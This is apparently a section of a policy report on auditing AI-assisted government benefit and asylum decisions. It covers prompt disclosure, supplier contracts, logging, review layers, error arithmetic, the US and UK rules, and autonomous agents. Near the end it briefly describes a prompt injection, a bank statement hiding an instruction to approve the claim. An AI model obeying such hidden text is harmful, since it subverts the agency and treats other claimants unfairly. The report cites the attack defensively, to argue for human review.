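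Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central departments to publish an entry about each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public. Each entry covers the tool's purpose, place in the decision, data and risks, but not individual cases. An asylum seeker who read a complete entry on the summary tool would learn that a summary probably exists, which is more than they learn now, but they would still need the summary itself. Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* reports that the Home Office also acknowledged not following the principles of the government's February 2025 AI Playbook. The department referred to its pilots, which came before the Playbook, but both national rollouts came after it.

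### Who can see the prompts

According to the ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, anything that staff at a British public body generate with AI for work is subject to freedom of information law, and so are their prompts. If the tool keeps old conversations, the public body has to search them, and it should move official content into its own systems. Information is not exempt merely because the model got it wrong.

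Requests for chatbot logs still often fail. In April 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2025) refused to release its staff's logs. Such requests can take a lot of work to answer, because an exported account may mix official questions with private ones that someone has to separate out. Keeping work chats in a work system from the start avoids this.

Tax officials were even less open. In 2023 Thomas Elsbury, a specialist in tax relief for research, asked whether the team that checks claims for this relief used language models. SCL's *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools* (2025) recounts that the tax authority, HMRC, first confirmed that it held relevant information, then refused to confirm or deny it. The tribunal rejected this change of position and ordered HMRC to give a proper answer. The ruling came nearly two years after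 Elsbury's request and dealt only with whether HMRC held the information.

*OIA Response* (2026), from New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation, concerns a request for the AI prompts used for a government report. The ministry published the response on its website within weeks.

Freedom of information works better for prompts than for individual records. A standing prompt applies to everyone, so an agency can publish each version once, with its dates of use. Mrs Dale's summary covers her health and income, so only she and her representatives should get it. They should receive it with the rest of the file when she appeals, without having to ask for it. A few prompts need protection, such as one that lists patterns suggesting fraud. The agency could give those to the appeal judge in private.

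### Contract terms that secure the evidence

An agency can only keep the records its supplier lets it have. The law firm Jones Walker lists what a single question to an AI office assistant may leave behind, including the prompt, the source material retrieved, the output, system logs and metadata. The supplier holds much of this and may delete it quickly. OpenAI, for example, has normally deleted business developers' logs after 30 days. A SNAP household has 90 days to ask for a hearing, so if Mrs Dale appealed in the third month, a supplier following that practice would have deleted its copy weeks earlier.

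The contract has to require the supplier to send the log to the agency's own system at the moment of use, in a format that other software can read. It should also specify the model version, require notice before any change, and require the supplier to keep retired versions available for testing for as long as claimants can appeal decisions made with them. Hearing officers and outside auditors need the right to see this material, and the supplier should agree in advance that commercial confidentiality will not stop claimants from seeing the output in their own cases. Both the credit agency SCHUFA and the developers of the Idaho care formula invoked trade secrets once disputes began.

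Canada's directive has the best existing example of such clauses. Departments that buy proprietary software must obtain every released version and keep the right to access and test it for an audit, an investigation or court proceedings, including through outside experts. The clause works well for software that runs on the department's own machines. Makers of frontier models seldom hand over the models themselves, so an agency that wants to use one will usually have to settle for a fixed version and the right to test it on the supplier's servers. An agency that needs more could use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The agency could then keep the exact version indefinitely, though the model might be less capable.

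Small public bodies have little power to negotiate any of this with suppliers. Lepper (2026) reports in *Information watchdog to publish guidance for councils on procuring AI* that the British regulator plans to publish a resource to help them. Standard contract clauses that every council could use would help more than advice, because a supplier can refuse one council's request much more easily than a condition shared by all its public customers.

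### What the record costs

Storing the logs costs little. A 50-page interview transcript has about 25,000 words, or 150 kilobytes of plain text. If a tool sends it to the model ten times, the log takes up about 1.5 megabytes. Logs for 100,000 such cases would take up 150 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. The larger costs come from connecting the logs to the case system, keeping them secure and finding the right entries when somebody asks for them.

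Privacy is a bigger worry. An asylum interview may describe torture or a person's sexuality, and every extra copy could be lost. An agency can avoid most copying by storing a reference to each document and a hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters it. The reviewer can then prove which version the model received without a second copy in the log. Claimants should also know that a model will read their papers. In its staff guidance, Australia's Department of Finance tells employees to confirm, before using AI on someone's information, that the person has received a privacy notice about it. The department also bars staff from putting personal or sensitive material into public chatbots, according to IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules*.

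An agency has to keep the log long enough to use it, but longer storage means more risk. One reasonable compromise is to keep everything until the periods for appeals and quality checks end, then delete the raw log but keep the reasons, the prompt version and the summary. The agency could still use this reduced record to find everyone affected by a faulty prompt years later.

Logging pages opened and minutes spent is also a way of monitoring staff. NARA describes an agency that captures the log of an employee's AI use to investigate that employee. In British asylum offices, where most caseworkers surveyed felt that quantity came first, a manager could easily turn minutes per file into a target. Caseworkers would then leave documents open while they did something else, and the data would lose its value for checking the tool. The Home Office told the regulator that it sets no targets for how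 often staff accept or reject its case-ranking tool's recommendations, and the same policy makes sense for these logs. Managers could see team totals, and individual entries only when someone disputes a decision or there is evidence of misconduct.

Officials who expect an audit may write their reasons to satisfy the auditor. They could make the reasons longer and vaguer with standard phrases that nobody can fault, or ask a model for reasons that sound thorough. Limiting the length of the reasons and requiring a page number for each decisive fact would discourage padding. The log should also record when a model drafted the reasons. Some officials will still take their doubtful questions to a private chatbot on their own phones, especially if they think managers will hold an honest question against them.

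## How assisted decisions should be reviewed

A complete decision record is useful only if someone checks it. Most agencies rely on an earlier safeguard, which requires an official to act before the model's output takes effect. People who have studied this safeguard, and some who have to staff it, disagree about whether it works.

Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Some forbid decisions made solely by software, some require that officials be free to override it, and others require meaningful human involvement. According to Green, the evidence suggests that people cannot do the checking these policies expect. He argues that the policies also help justify the use of faulty tools, because an agency or its supplier can point to the official who approved the result. He proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm for a given kind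 of decision at all, then show evidence that its planned human oversight works, and adopt the tool only after democratic public review and approval.

Green wrote before caseworkers had language models, and later evidence only partly supports him. The Los Angeles advisers answered 18.5% of questions correctly after a wrong suggestion. But the Allegheny child-protection workers declined to investigate 43% of the families whom a software fault had wrongly marked for investigation. The share of errors people catch depends on the task and on what other information they have, so an agency has to measure it.

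Others object that agencies no longer have the staff to review decisions. At a conference in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, who manages IT programmes and security at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), called a human in the loop "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He was talking about IT work, and USDA still reserves final SNAP decisions for state civil servants, but benefits offices are short of staff too. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, disagreed at the same event. He compared using AI to giving a child a gun, and said that whoever does so is still responsible for the consequences.

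Ho and colleagues think that well-tested tools could cut waits for benefits from months to days. During the pandemic, state unemployment agencies received up to 33 times their normal number of claims. One state estimated it needed at least three times as many staff, but its workforce grew by only 42%. People who wait months for money they are owed are also victims of error, and banning every tool would not help them.

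Campaigners want governments to rule out some uses. After the Dutch childcare scandal, Amnesty International called for a ban on using nationality or ethnicity in fraud risk scores. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) makes the milder recommendation that state leaders decide whether to use AI before they discuss how.

Green and Ho would both require agencies to produce evidence before using a tool. Ho and colleagues would compare the risk of a wrongful denial with and without the tool, whereas Green would exclude some uses however well the tool performs, and no test can settle that disagreement. But most tools in this field are already in use, and for those the practical problem is finding and correcting their mistakes.

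### How many errors get through

If officials review every output, the errors that reach claimants depend on two numbers:

remaining error rate = model's error rate × share of its errors that reviewers miss

The table applies this to an office that decides 10,000 cases a month. Suppose its staff, working alone, get 5% of cases wrong, or 500 a month.

| Wrong decisions per month | Reviewers miss 20% of errors | Reviewers miss 80% of errors |
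|---|---|---|
| Model wrong in 8% of cases | 160 | 640 |
| Model wrong in 2% of cases | 40 | 160 |

With the worse model and inattentive reviewers, the office does more harm than it did without a model. The better model with inattentive reviewers does no better than the worse model with attentive ones. An agency that switches to a more accurate model may therefore gain less than it expects, because reviewers who rarely see mistakes tend to stop looking for them. A miss rate of 80% is plausible, since the Los Angeles advisers missed about that share, although their questions were hard and they could not look anything up.

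The formula leaves out the errors reviewers introduce by changing correct outputs. If they wrongly change 1% of the worse model's correct outputs, they add 92 errors, which raises the total in the table from 160 to 252.

Few agencies know either number. The layers of review described below measure them or bring them down.

### Testing before use

An agency should test the tool on its own past cases, randomly assigning staff to work with or without it, and should also score the model's unedited output. The Colorado tool would have looked like a success if its test had not included staff working without it.

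Such tests need many more cases than most pilots include. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrong decisions from 5% to 8%, an agency needs about 1,050 cases in each group. The Home Office logged 429 in its whole pilot of asylum summaries. Small agencies could pool their results, as Nevada and West Virginia could for the risk-scoring product they have both bought. The sample also needs enough unusual cases, such as self-employed applicants or households with a disabled member, because a tool can do well on average and still fail them.

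Ho and colleagues respond to the objection that such evaluation is too difficult by citing the Internal Revenue Service, which evaluated its telephone help line as it gradually added machine assistance. Answers from a tax help line are easier to check than asylum decisions because they involve general questions rather than disputed facts. Unemployment claims are a closer match, and Colorado was able to run a trial with eight adjudicators and six reviewers.

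Magesh and colleagues caution that even a careful trial cannot reveal everything that happens in a working office, and recommend introducing a tool in stages. An agency should also repeat the trial on a smaller scale whenever the supplier changes the model or staff change the prompt.

After launch, the agency can have officials decide some cases without the tool. If software sends a random 5% of cases to officials who get no summary, the agency has 500 unaided decisions a month to compare with the rest. Deciding these cases also keeps some staff in practice, which the agency will need if it ever has to switch the tool off.

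### The file before the summary

In laboratory studies, asking people for their own estimate before showing them a score was among the more successful ways to reduce deference to the score. When the model writes a summary instead, the official can first read the file and enter the facts that decide the case, with their page numbers. The software can hide the summary until she has done so, then show where it differs from her entries.

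If Mrs Dale's caseworker had reviewed the documents before seeing the summary, she would have had to open all nine pages and would probably have found the invoices for home care. The summary would still have been useful afterwards as a check for anything she might have overlooked, like the American disability agency's Insight software.

The drawback is the extra reading time. For a nine-page file this is a few minutes, which the agency should accept. For a 50-page transcript it removes most of the reason for having the tool. For long transcripts, the index that the barristers suggested for the asylum tools is a better compromise, because the caseworker reads the pages it points to in the original. The index can still leave out a page, but it cannot replace the claimant's words with a paraphrase.

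### Stricter checks on denials

Reviewing every case twice would be too expensive, so agencies have to choose which decisions get more than one check before they take effect. One workable scheme has three tiers.

| Decision | Check before it takes effect |
|---|---|
| Full grant, and the documents agree | The caseworker alone |
| Denial, cut or termination of a benefit; refusal of asylum | A second official reads the original documents |
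| Finding of fraud, or a penalty | An investigator collects evidence, with no recommendation from a model |

Denials deserve more care because a person who loses food aid for three months cannot get those meals back. The second official should write down her own view before she sees the proposed result. Otherwise she may approve whatever the first official decided. Similarly, adding a second person did not reduce errors in the flight simulator.

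Stricter checks cause delay, which can be just as harmful. As of 2017, American veterans appealing decisions about their disability benefits waited an average of five to seven years for a ruling, and by one estimate that Magesh and colleagues cite, about 7% died while waiting. An agency should therefore set a deadline for the second check and keep paying existing benefits until it is complete.

If a denial takes twice as much work as a grant, tired officials may start granting doubtful claims. This can harm recipients, since an American household that receives too much in SNAP benefits may have to repay the excess even when the agency made the mistake. Random samples for review therefore have to include grants as well as denials.

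### Random samples, checked blind

A quality sample can measure how many errors remain after all the other checks, provided that the agency draws it at random from all finished cases and the checkers don't see the model's output or the first official's decision. Each checker decides the case afresh from the original documents and the rules, and lists the facts that settled it. If the result differs from the original, a third official works out which is right. Someone then looks at whether the model's summary contained the decisive facts. In the British asylum checks, a summary can pass without them.

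Suppose the checkers look at 300 cases and find no faults. If the true fault rate were 1%, the chance of drawing 300 sound cases in a row would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. The agency can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of cases checked. The size of the total caseload hardly matters. If the checkers find six faults, the best estimate is 2%, and the true rate probably lies between 0.7% and 4.3%.

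A sample in which checkers find no faults can be misleading for two reasons. Checkers miss some faults, and if they catch only 70% of them, 300 clean results rule out only fault rates above about 1.4%. The sample also includes few cases from small groups. If 5% of applicants need an interpreter, about 15 of the 300 cases will be theirs, and 15 clean results are compatible with a fault rate as high as 18%. An agency that wants to know how the tool treats these applicants has to draw a separate sample of them.

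American agencies already have much of what they need to review assisted decisions. States review SNAP cases every month, and Magesh and colleagues describe how federal and state teams audit a random sample of unemployment decisions every quarter. These teams would need to know which cases involved a model, and hide its output from the checker until the end of the check.

### Planted errors

A random sample of decisions shows how many errors got through, but a low number could mean either that the model made few mistakes or that the caseworkers caught many. To find out which, the agency can put test files with known faults into the ordinary queue and count how many the caseworkers correct. Airports test luggage screeners the same way, using software that sometimes adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag.

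Planting 100 faults a month would add 1% to the example office's caseload. If caseworkers corrected 60 of them, the true catch rate would probably be between 50% and 70%. Half the test files could include an invented fact and the other half could omit a real one, an error people are likely to catch less often. Pairs of files that differ only in the applicant's surname would reveal any selective adherence.

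The planted faults have to resemble the model's real ones, so the best source is the random sample. The test cases must belong to fictional applicants, or software must intercept them before any notice goes out. Managers should tell staff about the tests and not use the results to rank people. With 50 caseworkers, each would see two planted faults a month, too few to judge anyone by. The agency could still learn from the results that a page of reasons with no links to the file makes faults harder to catch, and it can fix that.

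### Appeals, stop rules and a named owner

Claimants find errors that checkers would miss, because they know their own lives. When a tribunal overturns a decision, someone should use the decision record to find the cause, search for other people affected by the same fault, and tell the caseworker how the case ended. The Robodebt officials did not search for others affected, and the Home Office recently could not tell caseworkers how their cases ended. The share of appeals that succeed is a poor estimate of the error rate, because the people who appeal are not a random sample of those refused and are probably not the ones in greatest difficulty.

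An agency should decide before launch what result would make it switch the tool off, because by the time bad results arrive the government may have already counted the savings in its budget, as Australia's had. Suppose that unaided staff get 5% of cases wrong and the office checks 300 cases a month. If the tool made no difference, the office would expect to find 15 errors a month, and a rule to suspend the tool at 23 or more would raise a false alarm in about 3% of months. If the true error rate doubled to 10%, the office would suspend the tool in the first month more than 90% of the time.

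A rise in the error rate to 7% would trigger the rule in only about one month in three, though it means 200 more wrong decisions every month. The office should therefore also combine its results over several months and set a second, lower limit for the total. If it finds a fault that affects everyone in some group, such as a prompt that leaves out medical costs, it should stop using the tool immediately, whatever the error rate.

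The agency should publicly name one senior official to apply these rules. That official should receive every result and have the power to suspend the tool without approval from the people who promised it would save money.

### What the review costs

The next table estimates the staff time for 10,000 decisions a month, of which 3,000 are denials or cuts. The minutes are assumptions, and an agency should replace them with its own figures.

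| Work | Calculation | Hours per month |
|---|---|---|
| Second official reads the file before a denial | 3,000 × 20 minutes | 1,000 |
| Blind check of a random sample | 300 × 45 minutes | 225 |
| Planted errors | 100 × 30 minutes | 50 |
| Tracing the cause of successful appeals | 100 × 30 minutes | 50 |
| Owner and one analyst | 2 × 140 hours | 280 |
| Total | | 1,605 |

At 140 working hours a month, the reviews would take between 11 and 12 full-time employees, or nearly ten minutes per case when spread over all 10,000 cases. The tool has to save more than that per case before the office gains any time. The British asylum summaries supposedly saved 23 minutes, which would be well above that if the figure holds, but the Colorado tool saved four seconds, which would not cover the review time.

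The second reading of denials makes up more than 60% of the cost, so a manager looking for cuts will start there, but its value does not depend on the model. If 17% of the 3,000 denials are wrong, which is the American rate for SNAP, and the second official catches 60% of those, she spares about 306 households a wrongful denial each month. This takes just over three hours of staff time per household. An office that cannot afford to read every denial twice should reread fewer of them before it cuts the random sample, which costs far less and is the only check that would reveal a problem with the others.

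### The American rules for high-impact AI

Federal agencies already have to do some of this. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), binds agencies such as the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) but does not directly cover the states that decide SNAP applications. It sets seven minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or otherwise significant effect on someone's rights, safety or access to services. OMB presumes that AI used to decide benefits claims, detect benefits fraud or assess asylum seekers is high-impact when its output is such a basis.

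The UK Government's AI Playbook (2025) bases its advice to departments on ten principles. The table compares both with the layers of review.

| Layer | American memo | Principles of the British Playbook |
|---|---|---|
| Test before use | Mandatory, with expected benefits compared with existing processes | Full testing before deployment |
| File before summary | Nothing | Nothing |
| Stricter checks by risk | Applies to high-impact uses only | People validate high-risk decisions |
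| Random sample | Periodic human review where feasible, no size given | Regular checks of the live tool, no size given |
| Planted errors | Periodic assessment of operators, no method given | Nothing |
| Appeals | Timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate | Users can report problems and prompt a human review |
| Stop rule | Agency must stop a use that breaks the rules | Plans to prevent harmful effects |
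| Named owner | One person signs to accept the risk | A review board or programme board |

The American memo is the stricter of the two. Before deployment, a reviewer who took no part in developing the tool must comment on the agency's impact assessment, and the person who formally accepts the risk must see those comments. An agency that cannot inspect a supplier's model must test it from outside, for instance by sending it queries and observing the answers. But an agency could meet every requirement in the memo without knowing what share of the model's errors its staff catch.

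The memo also lets an agency's chief AI officer waive a practice if it would increase risks overall or seriously impede critical operations. Small, short pilots are exempt if the same officer certifies them, and people affected by a pilot get a chance to opt out only "when possible". So far, agencies have most often avoided the practices by concluding that a tool is not high-impact.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the tools. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, which reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses and pulled back or retired four others. The Department of Labor listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal details from documents. The Environmental Protection Agency reclassified a records system as not high-impact,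 and the Department of Energy did the same with two Copilot products. NASA told reporters that its one high-impact tool had proper safeguards, but its inventory listed the independent review as unfinished. Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation had published no update. Homeland Security's high-impact tools include an app that identifies people from photographs taken by its agents.

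Some reclassifications may well be justified, since an assistant that drafts emails rarely decides anybody's rights. A completed form is only weak evidence that the testing was good. The inventories are still a better starting point than most countries have, because outsiders can see which agencies claim to have tested which tools and ask for the results.

The dispute over what counts as high-impact grew in August 2026, when the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human-resources agency, issued advice on AI in federal hiring. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), OPM thinks that tools for evaluating applicants are generally not high-impact. It reasons that if an official independently reviews the supporting data and logic before adopting the AI-assisted work, the official's review justifies the decision and the AI's output is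 not its principal basis. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, objected that a tool that summarises and recommends candidates will greatly influence who gets the job. He added that many agencies already use similar reasoning in their inventories.

OPM's reasoning is circular in practice. A tool would be much less risky if officials examined the data independently, but the exemption removes the duty to run the tests that could show whether they do. This reasoning is close to the second flaw that Green described, in which an official's presence makes an untested tool acceptable. OMB's text also weighs against it, since a tool can count as high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. An agency that wants the exemption could reasonably be required to show first how often its staff catch the tool's errors.

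### Britain's Playbook in practice

Most of the Playbook is advice, but the register of algorithms is compulsory. The government has since added an ethics framework for data and AI, in January 2026, and plans to update the advice on buying AI (UK Government, *Guidance for AI adoption*, 2026). The National Audit Office, the spending watchdog, has published a *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) for the committees that oversee audit and risk in public bodies. These committees are well placed to ask for the two numbers that determine the remaining errors, because their members do not run the tool or depend on its savings.

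Nobody can say how many departments follow the Playbook. Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* records that ministers told Parliament no single mandatory mechanism counts every AI tool in operation. *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the Ministry of Defence leaves individual staff to verify what AI produces. The same arrangement failed in the Deloitte case. If one of the ministry's documents turned out to contain an invented source, it could not readily find the others produced with AI, because it has no central record of them.

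The asylum tools are the best-documented test of the Playbook. The barristers' *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (Open Rights Group, 2026) also compares the tools with the Playbook's principles and concludes, among other things, that the Home Office had not adequately assessed how far they discriminate. The department has since carried out some of the regular checks that the Playbook calls for. But it has announced no failure rate at which it would suspend the summary tool, and it did not suspend the tool after the first check found a failure rate of 22%.

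### When an agent completes cases alone

When a software agent gathers the documents, applies the rules and issues the decision itself, no caseworker checks its decisions before they reach claimants, so the agent's error rate becomes the office's. An agent that decides 10,000 cases a month and gets 2% of them wrong issues 200 wrong decisions a month. That is fewer than the 500 by unaided staff in the example, so the agent could still be an improvement, but the agency would have to know both figures before handing over the work.

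Errors can also build up over the steps of a case. If an agent takes ten steps in each case, gets each step right 99% of the time, and any mistake spoils the result, it would get roughly 960 of 10,000 cases wrong. The real figure may be lower, because good agents sometimes notice and correct their own mistakes. Testing each step separately would still make the agent look much safer than it is, so a quality sample has to follow whole cases from the first document to the notice. The decision record therefore has to include every query the agent ran and every document it opened or skipped.

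Rojas would give agents minimal privileges and monitor networks and tools continuously. Both measures are sensible. For example, an agent that can read a wage database but not change it cannot corrupt the data. But this kind of monitoring detects agents that access things they should not, so it would miss an agent that misreads a payslip while staying within its permissions.

Holding decisions back for a day would help with that, because officials could check a sample and stop the batch if they found a fault. The office in the example makes about 500 decisions each working day. If officials check 30 of them at random before the notices go out, they have a 96% chance of finding a fault that affects one case in ten, but only a 26% chance of finding one that affects one case in a hundred. The daily check would take about 450 hours a month, and would protect well against sudden, widespread failures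 but poorly against rare ones.

Current rules differ on whether any of this is allowed. The Playbook's security advice calls for a person to review an action before the model carries it out, because hidden text in a document can instruct a model to do something its operators did not intend. An applicant could submit a bank statement containing an invisible instruction to approve the claim. OMB's memo covers fully autonomous systems but asks only for human oversight suitable to the use, with a fail-safe where practicable. It also counts silent inaction by software as a risk, which matters for agents because a claim that an agent leaves unprocessed produces no decision to sample. An agency should therefore compare the applications it received with the decisions it issued.

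The safest way to start is to let the agent grant claims and send the rest to a caseworker. But the caseworker would soon learn that the agent had not approved the files she receives, and she might read them looking for a reason to refuse. To prevent this, the office could also send caseworkers some of the claims the agent was ready to grant, without marking them, much as Britain's benefits department does with its model for advances.
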